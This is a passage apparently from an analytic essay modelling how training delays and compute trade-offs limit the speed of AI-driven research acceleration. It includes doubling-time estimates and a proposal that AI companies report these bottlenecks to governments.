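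The model tracks a small lead in capability. The lead makes later research more productive, but it also means the laboratory has already made the easier discoveries. The reproduction number R is the ratio of these two effects. The lead grows from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. In the standard growth model behind the formula for N, R is the same quantity as r.

The delay doesn't affect this threshold. It affects the speed. However much research the laboratory does, the lead can't grow at a rate faster than:

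**ln(R)/τ**

An improvement has no effect on research until the delay τ has passed, and then it returns at most R times as large. If R is 2, the lead can double at most every 120 days with a 120-day delay, or every 30 days with a 30-day delay. Burtsev uses half a year as a plausible delay, which would allow at most one doubling every six months at the same R.

Growth at this limit is still very fast, because the lead that doubles is itself measured in doublings of efficiency. If research yields one doubling in the first 120 days, it could yield two in the next 120 and four in the 120 after that. Over 360 days, the pace of progress would rise eightfold. With a 30-day delay, the same period would allow twelve such cycles, enough for a rise of about 4,000-fold, but the software would probably reach its limits long before that.

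The limit is much tighter for the lower estimates of r. These are the shortest possible doubling times at the two ends of Ho and Whitfill's range:

| R | Delay of 120 days | Delay of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 456 days | 114 days |
| 1.9 | 130 days | 32 days |
| 2 | 120 days | 30 days |

In Burtsev's equation, lost chips matter more than the delay at today's pace of efficiency gains, but less if the gains come much faster. Suppose R is 2, λ is 1 and the delay is 120 days. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as it does now, halving the speed of research slows the growth of the lead by 40%, while halving the delay speeds it up by 21%. If efficiency instead doubles every five days, halving the speed of research slows the growth by only 9%, and halving the delay speeds it up by 82%.

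At today's pace, a laboratory loses more by giving up research chips than it gains from a shorter training cycle. Late in an intelligence explosion, however, the gain is larger than the loss, so the laboratory should give up research to get its successors sooner. This strengthens the case for pausing research to train on more chips once progress is very fast, provided that the extra chips shorten the run. If a run has a minimum length, the delay between models can't be shorter than that, however the laboratory divides its compute.

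These figures describe small changes around an existing path and assume that R and τ stay constant over the period, but R falls as discoveries get harder. A single τ is also a simplification, since some improvements may reach the model in days through post-training while others take months because they need a new base model.

### How little direct evidence there is

None of these models is based on observations of a lab where AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues write that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes could limit progress, and they consider training runs the most important of these processes.

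Their own estimate of how fast progress could accelerate includes no training delay. They start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and average Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three fields, which gives an N of about 2.6. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A three-month training run that ended at that point would have begun almost four doublings earlier, so its model would use algorithms less than a tenth as efficient as the latest ones.

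If runs shrink as fast as progress accelerates, Davidson's extra doubling stretches the 17 months to about 23, and counting the harder research as well stretches them to about 38. The 38-month figure is probably too high, because it depends on their average λ of 1.4, at which any loss of research labour slows progress unusually sharply. With a λ of 1 and the same starting N, it would be about 32 months.

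Better data could narrow this range. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how far training runs and experiments hold back progress, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. A company could have a serious problem with contention and hardly any with delay, or the reverse. To separate the two, companies would also have to report how much research they put off while a successor trains, and how long a discovery takes to reach the researchers' own model.
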